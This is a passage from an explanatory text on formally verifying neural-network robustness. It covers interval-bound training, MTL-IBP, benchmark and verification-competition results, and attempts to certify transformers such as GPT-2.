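The other reason is that training changes the network in ways that tighten the bound. Intervals are loose in the example because they cannot cancel the two x2 terms. If training reduced both weights on x2 to zero, the rival score would become 2·ReLU(x1), and intervals would bound it by exactly 2. The network would then be easy to verify, and its smallest margin would still be 0.5.

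The network would also have lost the ability to use x2. At the input (0, 1), the original rival score is 1 and the new one is 0. If x2 carried useful information about the correct label, the network would classify less accurately. This is a general drawback of training with intervals, which penalises weights that cancel each other, even when those weights are necessary for accurate classification.

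### Mixing the two losses

A method called MTL-IBP reduces the cost by combining two losses:

(1 − w) × loss at an attacked input + w × loss from the interval bounds.

The attacked input is the worst one an attack could find, so its loss is at most the true worst loss, while the interval loss is at least the true worst loss. The developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 to set the combined loss between these two values. If an attack finds the worst input for the example network, w = 0.1 gives a combined loss of about 0.60.

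A small w constrains the network less, but intervals alone may no longer be enough to prove it robust. The developer still uses intervals during training because they are quick to compute, then uses branch and bound, a stronger verifier, for the proof after training.

Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and verified them with α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report the results from 2026, in which the wide networks have more channels per layer:

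| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

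The best certified accuracies here are 66.04% and 35.49% on CIFAR-10 and 28.35% on TinyImageNet. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, describes the networks as state of the art, but other kinds of network may do better at a particular ε.

The choice of ε strongly affects ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when the training and verification radius rose from 2/255 to 8/255, which is still only about 3% of the brightness range. Wong and Kolter certified more than 94% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, or 10% of the range, but digits are much easier to classify than photographs.

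At 2/255, the wide network had a higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but a lower certified accuracy. The lower certified accuracy may be due to the verifier. If the networks were in fact robust on every unanswered query, certified accuracy would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the standard one. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for further progress, because a more robust network brings little practical benefit if proving its robustness takes too much computation.

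For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 queries from these networks to cover a wide range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had earlier settled 24 of them within 100 seconds. On the other 36, it had needed more than 100 seconds or had exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so propagation without splitting was not enough to prove robustness for the harder images on any of these networks.

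### The largest networks with proofs

VGG16 is the largest network in the 2026 competition for which a tool proved robustness. The next largest are an image generator with up to 68 million parameters and the two-input networks with up to 67 million. The generator has only five inputs, and its property concerns the distance to a vehicle in the generated picture, so neither case is comparable to proving robustness when every pixel of a photograph can change.

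Tools can also attack networks with larger input spaces. On an aerospace benchmark with about 1.2 million inputs, four tools found counterexamples for all six queries. An attack needs to find only one bad input, so these results do not show that the tools could prove such a network robust.

For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest in size. It applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 12 transformer blocks and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It aims to show that the model's choice of next token stays the same under a small perturbation. The method builds its zonotope from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to each input. Computing this matrix for all 50,257 token scores would be intractable, so the method computes it for only some of them.

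Derivatives describe a function exactly only at one point, so the method multiplies its estimate by a safety factor to allow for how the function bends nearby. At a perturbation size of 0.002, a factor of 1.5 gave a positive result for 54% of the samples, but this factor also produced some unsound results. With a factor of 2, the share fell to 40%, and no unsound result appeared in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, BERT-tiny.

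A factor chosen because it passed 450 tests does not guarantee that the bound holds in untested cases. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence that zonotope calculations can run on a model of this size than that anyone has proved such a model robust.

The transformers in the competition are far smaller. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced one standard normalisation step with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unresolved when brightness could change by one step.

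Verifying the language models in use requires more than scaling to larger networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* perturbs the vectors that represent the input and leaves out the step that turns words into vectors. This suits images and sound, where the input can change by small amounts. The paper acknowledges that this kind of result may have limited practical meaning for language. Users change whole words, so a small ball around the vectors for one sentence may contain no other sentence.
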